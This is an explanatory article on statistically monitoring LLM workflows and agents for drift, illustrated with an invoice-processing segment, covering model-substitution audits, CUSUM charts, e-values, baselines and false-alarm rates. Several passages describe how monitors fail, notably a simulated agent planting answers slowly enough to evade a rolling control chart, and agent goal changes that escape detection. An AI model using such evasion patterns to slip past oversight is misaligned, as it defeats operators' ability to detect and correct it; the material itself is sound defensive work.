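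Gao and colleagues only compare answers to the same prompt. Each invoice normally arrives only once, so an operator would have to keep a fixed set of test invoices and run them repeatedly. A change in the mix of suppliers then can't trigger an alarm, but the test won't detect a change that affects only kinds of invoices missing from the set.

### Has the provider changed the model?

Gao and colleagues designed their test for customers who can't see which model a provider is running. Providers may change a model's output distribution by storing its weights at lower precision to save money (*quantization*) or by biasing its word choice so that they can later recognize its text (*watermarking*).

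The researchers compared original models with altered copies on 25 prompts that each asked for a continuation of a Wikipedia excerpt. With an average of ten continuations per prompt from each model, the test's median power was 77.4% at the 5% significance level. Power was much lower for 16-bit precision, the mildest alteration. The test also detected additional training on code more than half the time after only 42 training steps, although the prompts had nothing to do with code. A provider's update for some other purpose could therefore easily affect the invoice segment.

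A summer 2024 study tested 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models. It flagged 11 as different from Meta's published weights, and each audit cost less than a dollar. One provider's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. But a large difference did not always mean worse answers. On a coding task, the measured difference (MMD) explained only 39% of the variance in accuracy differences.

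*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) reports better detection with a different approach. As Karvonen and colleagues describe it, the auditor takes one response per prompt from the provider and typically 100 from a trusted local copy of the model. The auditor scores each response by how highly the local model ranks its tokens, then finds where the provider's score falls among the 100 local scores. If the two models are the same, every position is equally likely, so the positions should be uniformly distributed over many prompts.

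This method would work with invoices that arrive only once, although generating 100 local responses per invoice would take a lot of compute. It also requires the model's weights, so it can't be used with closed models, and the researchers did not test it against a provider who knows how the audit works.

An operator can also look for drift in conformal p-values, which are uniformly distributed for normal outputs. An unusually large number of p-values below 0.2 would suggest drift even if hardly any outputs cross the 1% threshold. As with Fisher's method, the shared calibration set has to be much larger than the batch, or there will be too many false alarms.

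An auditor who has a local copy of the model and can fix the provider's random seed needs far less text. Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98% of the provider's tokens then matched the local copy's exactly. Their test detected 4-bit quantization with an AUROC above 0.999 from 300 tokens.

*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares models by the tools they choose rather than the text they write. It presents 20 tasks, each with several tools that would work equally well, such as three ways to create a calendar entry, and runs each task 50 times. The test statistic is the squared distance between two models' choice frequencies. This is the squared MMD with the exact-match kernel, which works well here because each task typically has only four to six possible outcomes.

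Each of the three tests distinguished all 630 pairs of different models. Their results differed when the researchers changed only a model's *system prompt*, the standing instructions that come before a user's request. In 15 such comparisons, the test from Gao and colleagues raised an alarm in 10, the rank-based test in 8 and the tool test in 1. A system prompt of a single space triggered the Gao test for three of five models.

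Wang and colleagues count these alarms as false, which is right if the customer suspects the provider of substituting a model. But for the operator of the invoice segment, a hidden prompt that changes the text is real drift, so it would be a disadvantage that the tool test is insensitive to it. The tool test can also miss partial substitution. When GPT-4o-mini replaced GPT-4o for half of the requests, the test classified the mixture as genuine.

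### Control charts for continuous monitoring

The tests above compare two fixed samples and give one answer. An operator who runs such a test every day at the 5% level will get a false alarm about every 20 days. Testing after every output and stopping at the first significant result makes false alarms much more likely.

The *CUSUM* (cumulative sum) chart, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, takes one observation at a time. Let $z_t$ be the latest observation's distance from the baseline mean, in standard deviations. The chart starts at $S_0 = 0$ and updates by

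$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + z_t - k)$$

with an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds $h$. In normal times, the subtraction of $k$ keeps pulling the sum back to zero. After an upward shift larger than $k$, the sum tends to rise. Operators usually set $k$ to half the shift they want to detect. With $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$, a sequence might look like this:

| Observation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
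| $z_t$ | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.7 | −0.4 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| $S_t$ | 0 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 5.3 |

The chart raises an alarm at the eighth observation, although no single value is more than 2.1 standard deviations from the mean. A second sum, computed from $-z_t$, detects downward shifts. After an alarm, the operator looks for the cause and, if the change is acceptable, relearns the baseline.

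David Siegmund's approximation gives the average number of observations before an alarm. For one sum and a shift of $\delta$ standard deviations,

$$L \approx \frac{e^{-2\Delta b} + 2\Delta b - 1}{2\Delta^2}, \qquad \Delta = \delta - k,\quad b = h + 1.166$$

Without a shift, one sum raises a false alarm after about 938 observations on average, and both together after half that, 469. Standard tables give 465 for both. After a shift of one standard deviation, the chart takes about 10 observations to raise an alarm. A chart with limits at three standard deviations takes about 44, because each observation after the shift has only a 2.3% chance of falling outside the limits.

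At 10,000 outputs a day, a false alarm every 465 outputs means more than 21 false alarms a day. Raising $h$ to 11.4 reduces this to about one a month by the formula, while the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation grows only from 10 outputs to 23. But the formula assumes a normal distribution, and anomaly scores often have much longer tails. A single record with a $z$ of 12 would trigger the alarm. The operator can cap $z$ and should choose $h$ by replaying logs from normal periods.

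Batching reduces the number of observations and makes small shifts easier to detect. In batches of 100 invoices, the number of refusals usually has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 1. Doubling the refusal rate therefore shifts the mean by about one standard deviation, which the chart with $h = 5$ would detect after about ten batches, or 1,000 invoices. If the counts were normally distributed, the chart would raise a false alarm about every five days. The counts are skewed towards high values, so false alarms would be more frequent.

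### Tests that allow constant checking

An *e-value* is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if nothing has changed. It can be thought of as the payoff of a €1 bet against the claim that the refusal rate is still 1%. After each output, the operator multiplies the money by 2 if the segment refused and by 0.98/0.99 if it didn't. These factors are the ratios of the probabilities at a 2% rate to those at a 1% rate. If the rate is still 1%, the expected factor is

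$$0.01 \times 2 + 0.99 \times \frac{0.98}{0.99} = 1$$

so the bet is fair. The running total $M_t$ is called a *test martingale*. Ville's inequality limits how often it can become large by luck:

$$P(M_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } t) \le \alpha$$

An operator who waits for the money to reach €20 has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, no matter how often they check. If the rate is 2% from the beginning, reaching €20 takes about 770 outputs. Xie suggests such *anytime-valid* methods for deployed language models because repeated prompting and selective use of outputs undermine tests that assume a fixed sample.

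The guarantee has a cost if the change comes late. During one normal day of 10,000 outputs, the money shrinks by a factor of about $e^{31}$, and after a change it would take roughly 8,000 outputs to recover. The usual remedy is to start again from €1 whenever the total falls below that. In logarithms, this is a CUSUM:

$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + \ln e_t)$$

where $e_t$ is the factor for output $t$. The lifetime guarantee no longer applies, but an alarm at €$A$ still leaves at least $A$ outputs between false alarms on average. With $A = 300{,}000$, or one false alarm a month at most, the chart would detect the doubled refusal rate after about 3,200 outputs, which is eight hours.

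### Why correlated outputs raise false alarms

Most of the calculations above assume that outputs are independent. If each score instead has a correlation of 0.5 with the previous one, 0.25 with the one before that, and so on, the average of a large batch has three times the variance it would have with independent scores. An operator who assumes independence and sets limits three standard deviations from the mean has really set them only 1.7 away, and the share of normal batches outside them rises from 0.27% to about 8%.

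Refusals can cluster even more. If one supplier sends 30 blurred scans in a row, the segment may refuse all of them, and the €1 bet grows to about €1 billion. Ville's inequality doesn't apply here because its assumption is false. The chance of a refusal right after a blurred scan from the same supplier is much higher than 1%. Permutation tests have the same problem, because shuffling single outputs breaks up the clusters, so the random splits differ less than two normal samples would.

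The operator can instead shuffle whole supplier batches, or choose $h$ by replaying the normal log in its original order, which preserves the correlation. The operator can also predict each observation from earlier ones and chart only the prediction errors.

### CUSUM on agent runs

Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, tracks prediction errors within each run of an AI agent. A small neural network, trained only on healthy runs, predicts measurements of the next step's text, token probabilities and actions. The monitor keeps a separate cumulative sum (CUSUM) of errors for each of the three types of measurement and raises an alarm when the largest sum crosses a threshold. Dubey allows false alarms in 5% of runs and sets the threshold from the highest value in each healthy validation run, so correlation within a run doesn't invalidate the threshold.

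Dubey injected failures into live agents and measured detection on nine collections of runs with real tools, though not every collection contained every type of failure:

| Failure | Detected |
|---|---|
| Agent repeats itself in a loop | 48–100% |
| Series of tool errors | 17–100% |
| Abrupt change of goal | 66–86% on four of five collections |
| Malformed data from a tool | 5–50% |
| Wrong document from a search | 0–20% |

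Accumulation helped most when many steps remained after the failure began. Its detection rate was 9 percentage points higher than that of a single-step Mahalanobis distance when at most three steps remained, and 40 points higher when nine or more remained.

Dubey's monitor raised many false alarms when conditions changed. When it was calibrated on one language model and applied to another, it flagged 75% of healthy runs and had an AUROC of 0.527. Recalibrating it on the second model raised the AUROC to 0.885. In another test, the monitor caught 54% of failures and flagged 11 of 63 healthy runs. Fixed checks that recomputed totals and confirmed that the agent had made every required tool call caught 96% of the failures and flagged no healthy runs. Dubey wrote the checks after inspecting those failures, but on later runs they still caught 93% of failures and flagged none of the 64 healthy runs.

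The monitor also missed slow changes of goal, even though CUSUM is designed to detect small, persistent shifts. The network predicts each step from the preceding ones, so when the goal changes gradually, every step is close to its prediction and there is almost no error to add up. Charting prediction errors therefore reduces false alarms caused by correlation between steps but may miss gradual drift. Comparing steps with a fixed baseline makes gradual drift easier to detect but produces more of those false alarms.

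### Drift in long conversations

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested detectors on 100-turn dialogues in which a language model had to keep track of a budget, a stock of goods or something similar. Every turn had one exact answer. When the model received the full conversation each time, accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. GPT-4o-mini's repeated answers to the same question became more alike, with average similarity rising from 0.94 to 0.98, so a monitor checking for less stable answers would have missed the drop in accuracy. The answers' logical coherence fell only from 0.54 to 0.47.

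Şenol also ran dialogues in which the model received a correct summary of the current state instead of the conversation. This prevented the collapse, so the main remaining changes were those Şenol had scheduled in question difficulty. A CUSUM on average accuracy over 20 turns detected the change within 33 turns in 6 of 18 dialogues for Llama 3 70B and 1 of 18 for Gemma 3 12B. An operator wouldn't have this signal, since measuring accuracy requires the right answers. A rule based on coherence, which doesn't require them, raised an alarm in 11 of the 18 dialogues for Llama and 16 for Gemma, but also in 6 and 3 of the 12 where difficulty stayed the same.

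Part of the problem was the CUSUM's design, which prevented any alarm before turn 40. A later version without this delay detected 14 of 18 changes for Llama, with false alarms in 3 of 12 unchanged dialogues. The more basic problem was a lack of data. If accuracy falls from $p_0$ to $p_1$, a threshold on average accuracy over $W$ turns in $m$ dialogues has an 80% chance of detecting the drop, at a 5% false-alarm rate, only if

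$$p_0 - p_1 \ge \frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{\sqrt{mW}}$$

If normal accuracy is 80% and the monitor uses 20 turns from each dialogue, the smallest drop it can detect is 24 percentage points with one dialogue, 10 with six and 5 with 18. If it checks after each of 67 turns and divides the 5% false-alarm rate among those checks, the smallest detectable drops rise to 38, 15 and 9 points. Correlation between turns raises them further. The scheduled changes lowered accuracy by only 10 to 30 points.

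When Şenol combined six dialogues at a time, the CUSUM detected all three kinds of scheduled change for both models. It also raised a false alarm in one of the four unchanged groups, but four groups are far too few to establish a false-alarm rate. A workflow that runs a few times a day would also have too little data, but the invoice segment wouldn't, because it produces over 400 outputs an hour.

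More data would not have solved the problem in the dialogues with full history. Accuracy began to fall in the first few turns even in the dialogues meant to define normal behavior, where the questions never became harder. In most configurations, no accuracy threshold kept false alarms within 5%.

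## Which past outputs should define normal, and when should they be replaced?

The invoice operator's first baseline came from a single month of records, September. That was plenty of data, but it included no annual insurance premiums or year-end credit notes. In January the audit model would score these as strange, and the clerk would have to check many correct records.

The history should cover a full business cycle, usually a year, because some kinds of invoice may arrive only at certain times. If a rare kind makes up one invoice in 10,000 and arrives evenly through the year, a month of 300,000 invoices contains about 30 of them. But if they all arrive in January, the September log contains none, and a bigger sample from September would not add any.

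Over a year, the segment is likely to change. Xie notes that the distribution of responses may reflect the model, the rule for choosing tokens, the retrieval system and other conditions of deployment. The operator should store all of these with every record, along with the prompt and the tools. Otherwise, a year of records will mix several segments that nobody can separate afterwards.

The operator can get a full year of outputs from a single version by keeping last year's invoices and running them through the current segment. The training set can include a sample of the common kinds of invoice and every rare one. The calibration set needs the natural mix, because extra rare invoices would move the threshold away from its 1% target. Rerunning works less well if the segment uses a source that has since changed, such as the supplier register.

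The training, calibration and test sets should come from successive periods. The operator might train on the first ten months, calibrate on the eleventh and test on the twelfth. A random split would scatter a supplier's batch of near-identical invoices across all three sets, which would make the test too easy, and it would hide drift. If the threshold is set on 20,000 calibration records to flag 1% of normal records, 10,000 normal records from the following month should produce about 100 alarms, give or take a dozen. If they produce 180, either the threshold is out of date or the month is unusual. For a seasonal peak in January, last January's invoices, rerun through the current segment, may be a better calibration set than November's.

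### Starting with little history

A new segment has no such log. Reiss, Kour and colleagues (2024), in *From Zero to Hero*, studied this problem for chatbots that should recognize questions outside their permitted topics. Their method embeds a description of each topic. It assigns each incoming question to the nearest topic, then moves that topic's embedding to the median of the description and the questions assigned to it. A question's anomaly score is its distance to the nearest topic. They chose the median because some early questions are themselves anomalies.

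In one test on banking questions, 5% of the incoming questions were out of scope. These are AUROCs averaged over the stream up to each point:

| Method | First 10% of questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest past question | 0.648 | 0.822 |
| Descriptions only | 0.831 | 0.831 |
| Both | 0.823 | 0.892 |

The first 10% is only about 50 questions, and at that stage the descriptions alone did slightly better than the combination. Describing a topic by its name alone gave an AUROC of 0.607, while describing it with an example question written by ChatGPT gave the 0.831 in the table. This suggests that, for a new invoice segment, writing a few sample notes would work better than listing what the notes may be about. But the experiment scored questions by topic, which embeddings capture best.

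A new segment can reuse the audit model trained on a similar segment, such as one that processes receipts. The threshold should still come from the new segment's own outputs, since Dubey's monitor raised many false alarms when it was calibrated on a different language model. The invoice segment produces the 99 calibration outputs needed for a 1% target in about 15 minutes, but a segment with five outputs a day needs 20 days.

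Test runs can fill the gap. If clerks used to enter invoices by hand, the operator can run those old invoices through the segment and compare each record with the clerk's. The comparison also lets the operator remove most of the bad outputs from the history, which is hard to do later. The test invoices have to be varied, because running 50 invoices a hundred times each produces 5,000 records but reveals little about how the segment handles other invoices.

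### When the history contains errors

Suppose 200 of 10,000 calibration outputs are bad, all of the same kind, and they have the 200 highest scores. At a 1% target, the system flags a new output only if at most 99 calibration scores are as high as its own. The threshold is therefore the 100th-highest score, in the middle of the bad outputs, and about half of new errors of that kind pass. With a clean calibration set, the system would have flagged nearly all of them. If a share $c$ of the calibration outputs is bad and scores highest, the share of such errors that the system still catches is roughly

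$$\frac{\alpha}{c} \qquad \text{for } c > \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the target false-positive rate. At 10% bad outputs and a 1% target, it catches a tenth.

False alarms become rarer at the same time, so the problem can look like an improvement. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, prove a bound on the false-positive rate:

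$$P(p \le \alpha) \le \alpha - \frac{n_1}{n_0+1}\bigl(1-\alpha-\mathbb{E}[\hat F_1]\bigr)$$

Here $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the numbers of normal and bad calibration outputs, and $\hat F_1$ is the share of bad outputs scoring at or below the threshold. In the example, $\hat F_1$ is about 0.5, and the bound falls from 1% to 0.01%. An operator who sees almost no alarms may conclude that the segment is working well. If the bad outputs tend to score lower than the normal ones, the bracketed term becomes negative, and the false-positive rate can exceed its target.

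Deleting the highest scores is a tempting remedy, but it also deletes unusual normal outputs. Bashari and colleagues instead have people check the 50 highest scores and remove only the confirmed anomalies. They tested this on six sets of images with a 1% target. Recall is relative to that of the uncleaned calibration set:

| Calibration set | False-positive rate, 3% bad | Recall, 3% bad | False-positive rate, 5% bad | Recall, 5% bad |
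|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncleaned | 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.4% | 1.00 |
| Highest scores deleted unchecked | 2.7% | 2.79 | 3.6% | 4.16 |
| 50 highest checked | 1.0% | 1.52 | 0.8% | 1.79 |
| All bad outputs removed | 1.0% | 1.55 | 0.9% | 1.96 |

Unchecked deletion has the highest recall only because its false-positive rate is far above the target. With a small clean calibration set built from the 50 checks, the detector flags nothing, because 50 outputs are too few for a 1% target.

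Their approximate guarantee allows up to $\alpha(n+1)$ checks, where $n$ is the number of calibration outputs. In the invoice example, that is 100 checks, which would take a clerk about an afternoon. Checking the 100 highest-scoring outputs would remove half of the 200 bad ones and raise the share of new errors caught from about 50% to 99%. But this works only for errors that already score high. The missing early-payment discount would not be among the top 100, because the audit model learned it as normal.

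Errors in the training set are therefore worse than errors in the calibration set. *IMPACT* (2026) describes how time-series detectors trained on contaminated data miss new anomalies that resemble those in the training set.

Some methods try to remove the anomalies before training. One uses a group of one-class classifiers to filter out suspected anomalies. Another, called Latent Outlier Exposure, alternates between guessing which examples are anomalous and training the detector on those guesses. *Robust Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection via Federated Learning with Selective Aggregation* (2026) treats the second method as the state of the art. According to *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (Patra and Ben Taieb, 2025), both methods require knowing what share of the data is anomalous, but the operator is usually trying to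 find that out.

Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026) avoid that requirement in *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*. They train an autoencoder and track how well it reconstructs each example in the early rounds of training. Most anomalies follow unusual paths over these rounds, so the method deletes examples whose paths resemble few others. They report an average F1 gain of 11.2% across eight detectors and ten datasets. They acknowledge that rare cases may carry useful information, but treat them as harmful noise. This is a serious drawback for the invoice segment, because the method might delete the yen invoices and credit notes that the operator extended the history to include.

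Patra and Ben Taieb leave the contaminated detector as it is and correct its scores with a second source of evidence. If $T(x)$ is high when the evidence suggests that output $x$ is normal, the corrected anomaly score is

$$s'(x) = s(x) - \frac{T(x)}{\beta}$$

where a smaller $\beta$ gives the evidence more weight. In the invoice segment, $T$ could come from a language-model judge that reads the payment terms.

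The correction depends on the quality of the evidence. In tests on images with 10% contamination, the evidence came from CLIP, a model that compares pictures with text. On one set of product photographs, the correction raised a detector's AUROC from 0.27 to 0.63. On another, where CLIP alone reached only 0.66, the correction reduced a good detector's AUROC from 0.89 to 0.69. A version that chooses $\beta$ automatically limited some of these losses but reached only 0.73 on the second set.

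### Frozen and rolling baselines

Even a clean history goes out of date. The operator can freeze the baseline or keep updating it to cover a recent period, such as the last 30 days.

Suppose the average length of the clerk's note rises by 0.01 standard deviations a day. The days in a 30-day window are on average 15.5 days old, so the rolling mean lags the current average by at most about 0.16 standard deviations. A frozen baseline lags by 1.0 standard deviation after 100 days.

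If the chart also estimates normal variation from the window, a faster drift is no easier to detect. A steady rise spreads out the daily averages in the window, which widens the control limits. Ignoring random noise, today's average is then always

$$\sqrt{3 \times 31/30} \approx 1.76$$

standard deviations above the window's mean, whether the drift is 0.01 a day or 1. That is well inside the usual limit of three. With enough outputs a day, the chart might raise an alarm when the drift begins, while most of the window is still flat. After 30 days that chance has gone.

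Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) demonstrate both sides of the trade-off in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*. They simulated five AI agents that used their own databases to answer questions and learned from one another. Ten of the 50 questions had answers that changed over time, so the agents had to keep learning. They reduced the group's state to one number per round and plotted it on a control chart. A chart with fixed limits raised repeated false alarms as the agents learned, while one with a rolling window of 200 rounds raised few.

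They then made one agent give a planted answer to a growing share of questions, up to 75%. When the share rose over ten rounds, the rolling chart detected it clearly. When it rose over 800 rounds, the chart's limits moved with it, and the plotted values stayed mostly within them. The slow attack also did more lasting harm, with the other agents' accuracy falling gradually and settling at a lower level.

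Helm and colleagues prove that once a constant shift has lasted as long as the window, the chart is no more likely to raise an alarm than before the shift. A CUSUM chart has the same problem if its reference also rolls. The proof assumes independent observations, which their simulation doesn't produce, and they replaced the language model with a simple function for the 100 repetitions of each attack. But the result hardly depends on the simulation, because subtracting a recent average removes any shift that has stayed constant for long enough.

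A frozen baseline has the opposite problem of raising false alarms when the workflow changes. If a harmless prompt edit raises the anomaly scores of normal outputs by one standard deviation, and those scores follow a normal distribution, a threshold set to flag 1% of normal outputs will flag about 9%. That is over 900 false alarms a day until someone replaces the baseline.

Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both accept legitimate change and detect every slow attack. This may be true of a monitor that receives only outputs, but the operator also has a version log and usually knows when and why the prompt changed.

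### Replacing the baseline on purpose

The operator can therefore freeze the baseline between known changes and replace it when one occurs. Before switching to a new model or prompt, they run both versions on the same 2,000 recent invoices and have someone check the records that differ. If the new version is acceptable, its records go into a new calibration set, and the new threshold takes effect when the new version does. The audit model may need retraining too. The operator keeps the old baseline in case they have to switch back.

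Sometimes outputs shift with no entry in the log, for example because the provider updated the model. Xie suggests that the old guarantees may then need to be suspended and rebuilt. In the meantime, the workflow can send more records to people or turn off the affected feature. Operators should find the cause before relearning the baseline, because a baseline relearned straight after an alarm will treat whatever caused the alarm as normal.

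Repeated replacement can still hide gradual change. Five updates that each shift the notes by 0.2 standard deviations may all look harmless, but together they shift them by 1.0. To catch this, the operator can keep the first approved baseline and compare the current segment with it every month on a fixed set of test invoices. A difference goes to a scheduled review instead of setting off an alarm. The trade-off remains, but someone then has to decide whether the accumulated change is acceptable.

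### Learning from reviewed alarms

The clerk labels each reviewed alarm as an error or a false alarm, and the operator should remove the confirmed errors from the history but keep the false alarms. If the operator drops everything flagged, each new threshold is set from a history that is missing its most unusual normal outputs. With a 1% target and an unchanged scoring rule, the false-positive rate rises to about 2% after the first such update and to 9.6% when the tenth threshold takes effect.

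Careful review of alarms still gives a biased picture, because nobody reviews the outputs the system did not flag. In the earlier example of one day's errors, the system flags 60 bad records and misses 40. The clerk removes the 60, and the 40 enter the history as normal. Over a month, that adds 1,200 errors of the kinds the audit model already misses, and retraining on them makes it more likely to miss similar errors.

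The remedy is to review a random sample of unflagged records. Reviewing fifty a day would find about six errors a month, each representing roughly 200 in the log. This sample gives only a rough estimate of the total, but it can reveal a kind of error that never triggers an alarm.

Updates based on such labels also need a test before they take effect. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes such a test for a tool that monitors AI coding assistants. The tool scores users' prompts, not the assistant's outputs, by comparing them with short descriptions of good and bad working habits. Users mark each alert as right or wrong. The tool multiplies a description's weight by 0.7 when it causes a wrong alert and by 1.1 when it causes a right one, so three right alerts don't offset one wrong one. The tool then recomputes AUROC on a test set. It accepts the update if AUROC rises by more than 0.005,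 rejects it if AUROC falls by more than 0.01, and marks anything in between as marginal.

The test set has 50 good prompts and 50 bad ones, which make 2,500 good-bad pairs. A rise of 0.005 is about 13 pairs, so a single prompt moving past 13 others can determine whether the tool accepts an update. Wang had also used mistakes on this set to write new descriptions, so the set was no longer independent.

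The labels come only from alerts that fired, so users never correct a miss. An invoice operator who copies the design should add the errors found in the random reviews to the test set and keep them out of training. Otherwise an update that makes the audit model worse at finding those errors could pass the test.

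## How many alarms are false, and what is done with them?

The probability that a flagged record is bad depends on how common bad outputs are as well as on the audit model. When bad outputs are rare enough, nearly every alarm is false, even with a good detector.

### The base-rate calculation

Let $\pi$ be the base rate, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-positive rate. A share $\pi r$ of all outputs is bad and flagged, and a share $(1-\pi)f$ is normal but flagged anyway. Precision is therefore

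$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose that one of the 10,000 payment records a day is bad, and that the audit model performs as well as Skynet, for which Zhang and colleagues report a recall of 89.4% and a false-positive rate of 0.89%. On an average day it catches 0.894 bad records and flags 9,999 × 0.0089, or about 89, normal ones. Precision is 0.894 / 89.9, which is about 1%. With more bad records, the same audit model does much better:

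| Base rate | Bad records a day | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 89 | 88 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 8.9 | 89 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 0.9 | 89 | 1% |

In Skynet's own test, precision was 99.3%, because 808 of the 1,370 runs were anomalous. Skynet's false-positive rate could plausibly be from 0.3% to 2%, which would mean 30 to 200 false alarms a day.

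The formula is easier to interpret in terms of odds:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{r}{f}$$

Here $r/f$ is about 100, so an alarm multiplies the odds that a record is bad by 100, from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100. If the audit model caught every bad record, precision would rise only from about 1% to 1.1%, whereas halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 2%.

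Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about systems that detect computer break-ins. He imagined a small office network that logs 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. If a detector caught 70% of intrusions and raised one false alarm per 100,000 events, 58% of its alarms would be real. With one false alarm per 1,000 events, only about 2% would be real, even if it caught every intrusion. Several of the detectors he reviewed had false-positive rates 10 to 1,000 times higher than the 1 in 100,000 he considered necessary. He had to assume the number of intrusions because few measurements were available.

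In the invoice example, half of the alarms would be real only if the false-positive rate fell from 0.89% to about 0.009%. To reach that rate with 20,000 calibration records, the system could flag a record only if it scored higher than all 20,000. Recall at that threshold would probably be far below 89%.

The right base rate depends on what the operator counts as bad. Published invoice extractors get several percent of fields wrong, so misread digits may be at least as common as the bad outputs in the top row of the table. Payments to a criminal's bank account are much rarer. The same audit model can therefore be useful for catching ordinary mistakes but produce almost only false alarms when the operator is looking for fraud.

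### Alarms across many segments

False alarms add up across segments just as they do across the steps of a run. With 20 independent segments, each with a false-positive rate of 1%, the share of normal runs with at least one alarm is

$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 18\%$$

At 10,000 runs a day, a detector that flags about 18% of runs would flag about 1,800 a day. If one run in 10,000 is bad, only about one in 2,000 flagged runs is bad.

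To flag only 1% of normal runs, the operator would have to lower the false-alarm rate per segment to about 0.05%. Each segment would then need about 2,000 calibration outputs, because with fewer, a conformal p-value can't get that low. A segment with 100 outputs a day would take 20 days to produce them.

False alarms usually aren't independent, however. An invoice in an unfamiliar language may set off alarms in several segments at once, so fewer than 18% of normal runs would have an alarm, but some would have many. The average would still be 2,000 alarms a day. Grouping alarms by run saves the clerk from checking the same invoice five times, and grouping them by supplier can also help, since one explanation often covers a whole batch.

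### Where false alarms come from

Most false alarms have one of five causes, each with a different remedy:

| Cause | Invoice example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| New but valid input | A supplier sends the first invoice in Polish | Check a few such records and add them to the baseline |
| Rare valid case | The annual insurance premium arrives in January | Keep at least a year of history and compare the premium with last year's |
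| Upstream format change | The scanning service starts writing 1.530,40 instead of 1,530.40 | Convert numbers to one format before scoring |
| Model update | The new version of the segment's model writes two-sentence notes instead of one | Recalibrate on the new version's outputs before switching |
| Too simple a model of normal | A wholesaler's invoices always have 200 line items, but the audit model compares every record with one average length | Compare records with others from the same supplier |

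In the scanning example, alarms can occur even if the segment still records every total correctly. If the audit model measures the share of a record's numbers that also appear on the invoice, that share drops when the record and the invoice format numbers differently.

False alarms on new kinds of input can be easy to fix. In the experiment by Feng and colleagues, adding 20 Swahili conversations to the baseline data removed most of the false alarms on Swahili text. Rare cases are harder because examples accumulate slowly. Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* gives an example from healthcare, where an authorized user might log in several times in three months and then not return for six months or a year. A system that treats any return after a long absence as suspicious will flag this user's legitimate login.

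The timing of the alarms often suggests the cause. If alarms suddenly increase for many suppliers on the same day, the version log may show a new model or scanning service. If alarms continue for a supplier with thousands of past records, the model of normal is probably too simple, since the audit model has had plenty of examples to learn from.

Some false alarms would remain even if the operator fixed all five causes, because the threshold is set to flag about 1% of normal records. New inputs, format changes and model updates add alarms on top of that 1%, and fixing these causes brings the number back down. Rare cases and an overly simple baseline mostly affect which records make up the 1%.

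Suppose the wholesaler sends 60 invoices a day, and all of them are among the 100 false alarms. Once the operator compares records by supplier, those alarms stop. If the operator then resets the threshold to flag 1% again, 60 other normal records take their place. The lower threshold also catches more bad records, but an operator who wants fewer false alarms should leave the threshold where it was.

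Another remedy is to keep updating the baseline. The AWS guidance page *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends a separate baseline for each agent, updated as normal behavior evolves. Updating reduces the false alarms that follow a change but, as with any rolling baseline, can hide slow drift.

### What operators have found

Few companies publish what happened to their alarms. Snowflake, a cloud data company, is an exception. It tested a detector on records of AI-agent sessions from inside the company and reviewed 610 sessions that the detector had flagged:

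| Result of the review | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |
| Needs more context | 26 | 4.3% |
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |

Precision was therefore between 3.4% and 8.0%, depending on how many of the 28 unresolved sessions were bad. Most of the legitimate work resembled an attack in its mechanics, including defensive security reviews, permission checks and attempts to fix a broken software environment. Snowflake concluded that neither the mechanics nor the model's confidence could replace knowing who had asked for the work and whether they were allowed to ask for it.

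The detector looks for misuse of computer systems, and a triage step sends selected items to a separate stage for judgment, so it isn't a pure learned baseline. A baseline learned from past sessions might have treated the security staff's weekly permission checks as normal, so its false alarms could have been quite different. Snowflake also warns against treating the results as a measure of accuracy in production, because the reviewers saw only flagged sessions and applied conservative criteria. The results don't include the number of sessions the detector passed, so they can't be used to calculate a false-positive rate or recall.

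Context matters for invoices too. A record with a new bank account looks the same whether the supplier has changed banks or a criminal has sent a forged invoice. The information that distinguishes the two may be in an email exchange or the supplier register, and the audit model can't use it unless the operator supplies it.

Abnormal AI, which sells behavioral security software, asked security staff about the same problem in its 2026 survey. According to IT Brew, 43.6% of the 525 professionals surveyed, all at organizations with more than 1,000 employees, had difficulty defining normal behavior for AI agents. Help Net Security reports that respondents most often cited false positives and the difficulty of defining normal as obstacles to wider use of behavioral baselines. Just over half said their organizations typically needed at least four hours to investigate an anomaly and fix its cause.

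The survey comes from a vendor that sells to the market it surveyed, and the answers are estimates rather than measured times. The four hours also cover anomalies of every kind and include repairs, which a false alarm doesn't need. If each of the 90 daily alarms in the invoice segment took four hours, the operator would need 45 people working eight-hour days. Comparing a record with an invoice more plausibly takes five minutes, so one clerk could check all 90 in seven and a half hours. That is nearly a full working day for each bad record found, which may be worthwhile for an €18,000 payment but not for a clumsy note.

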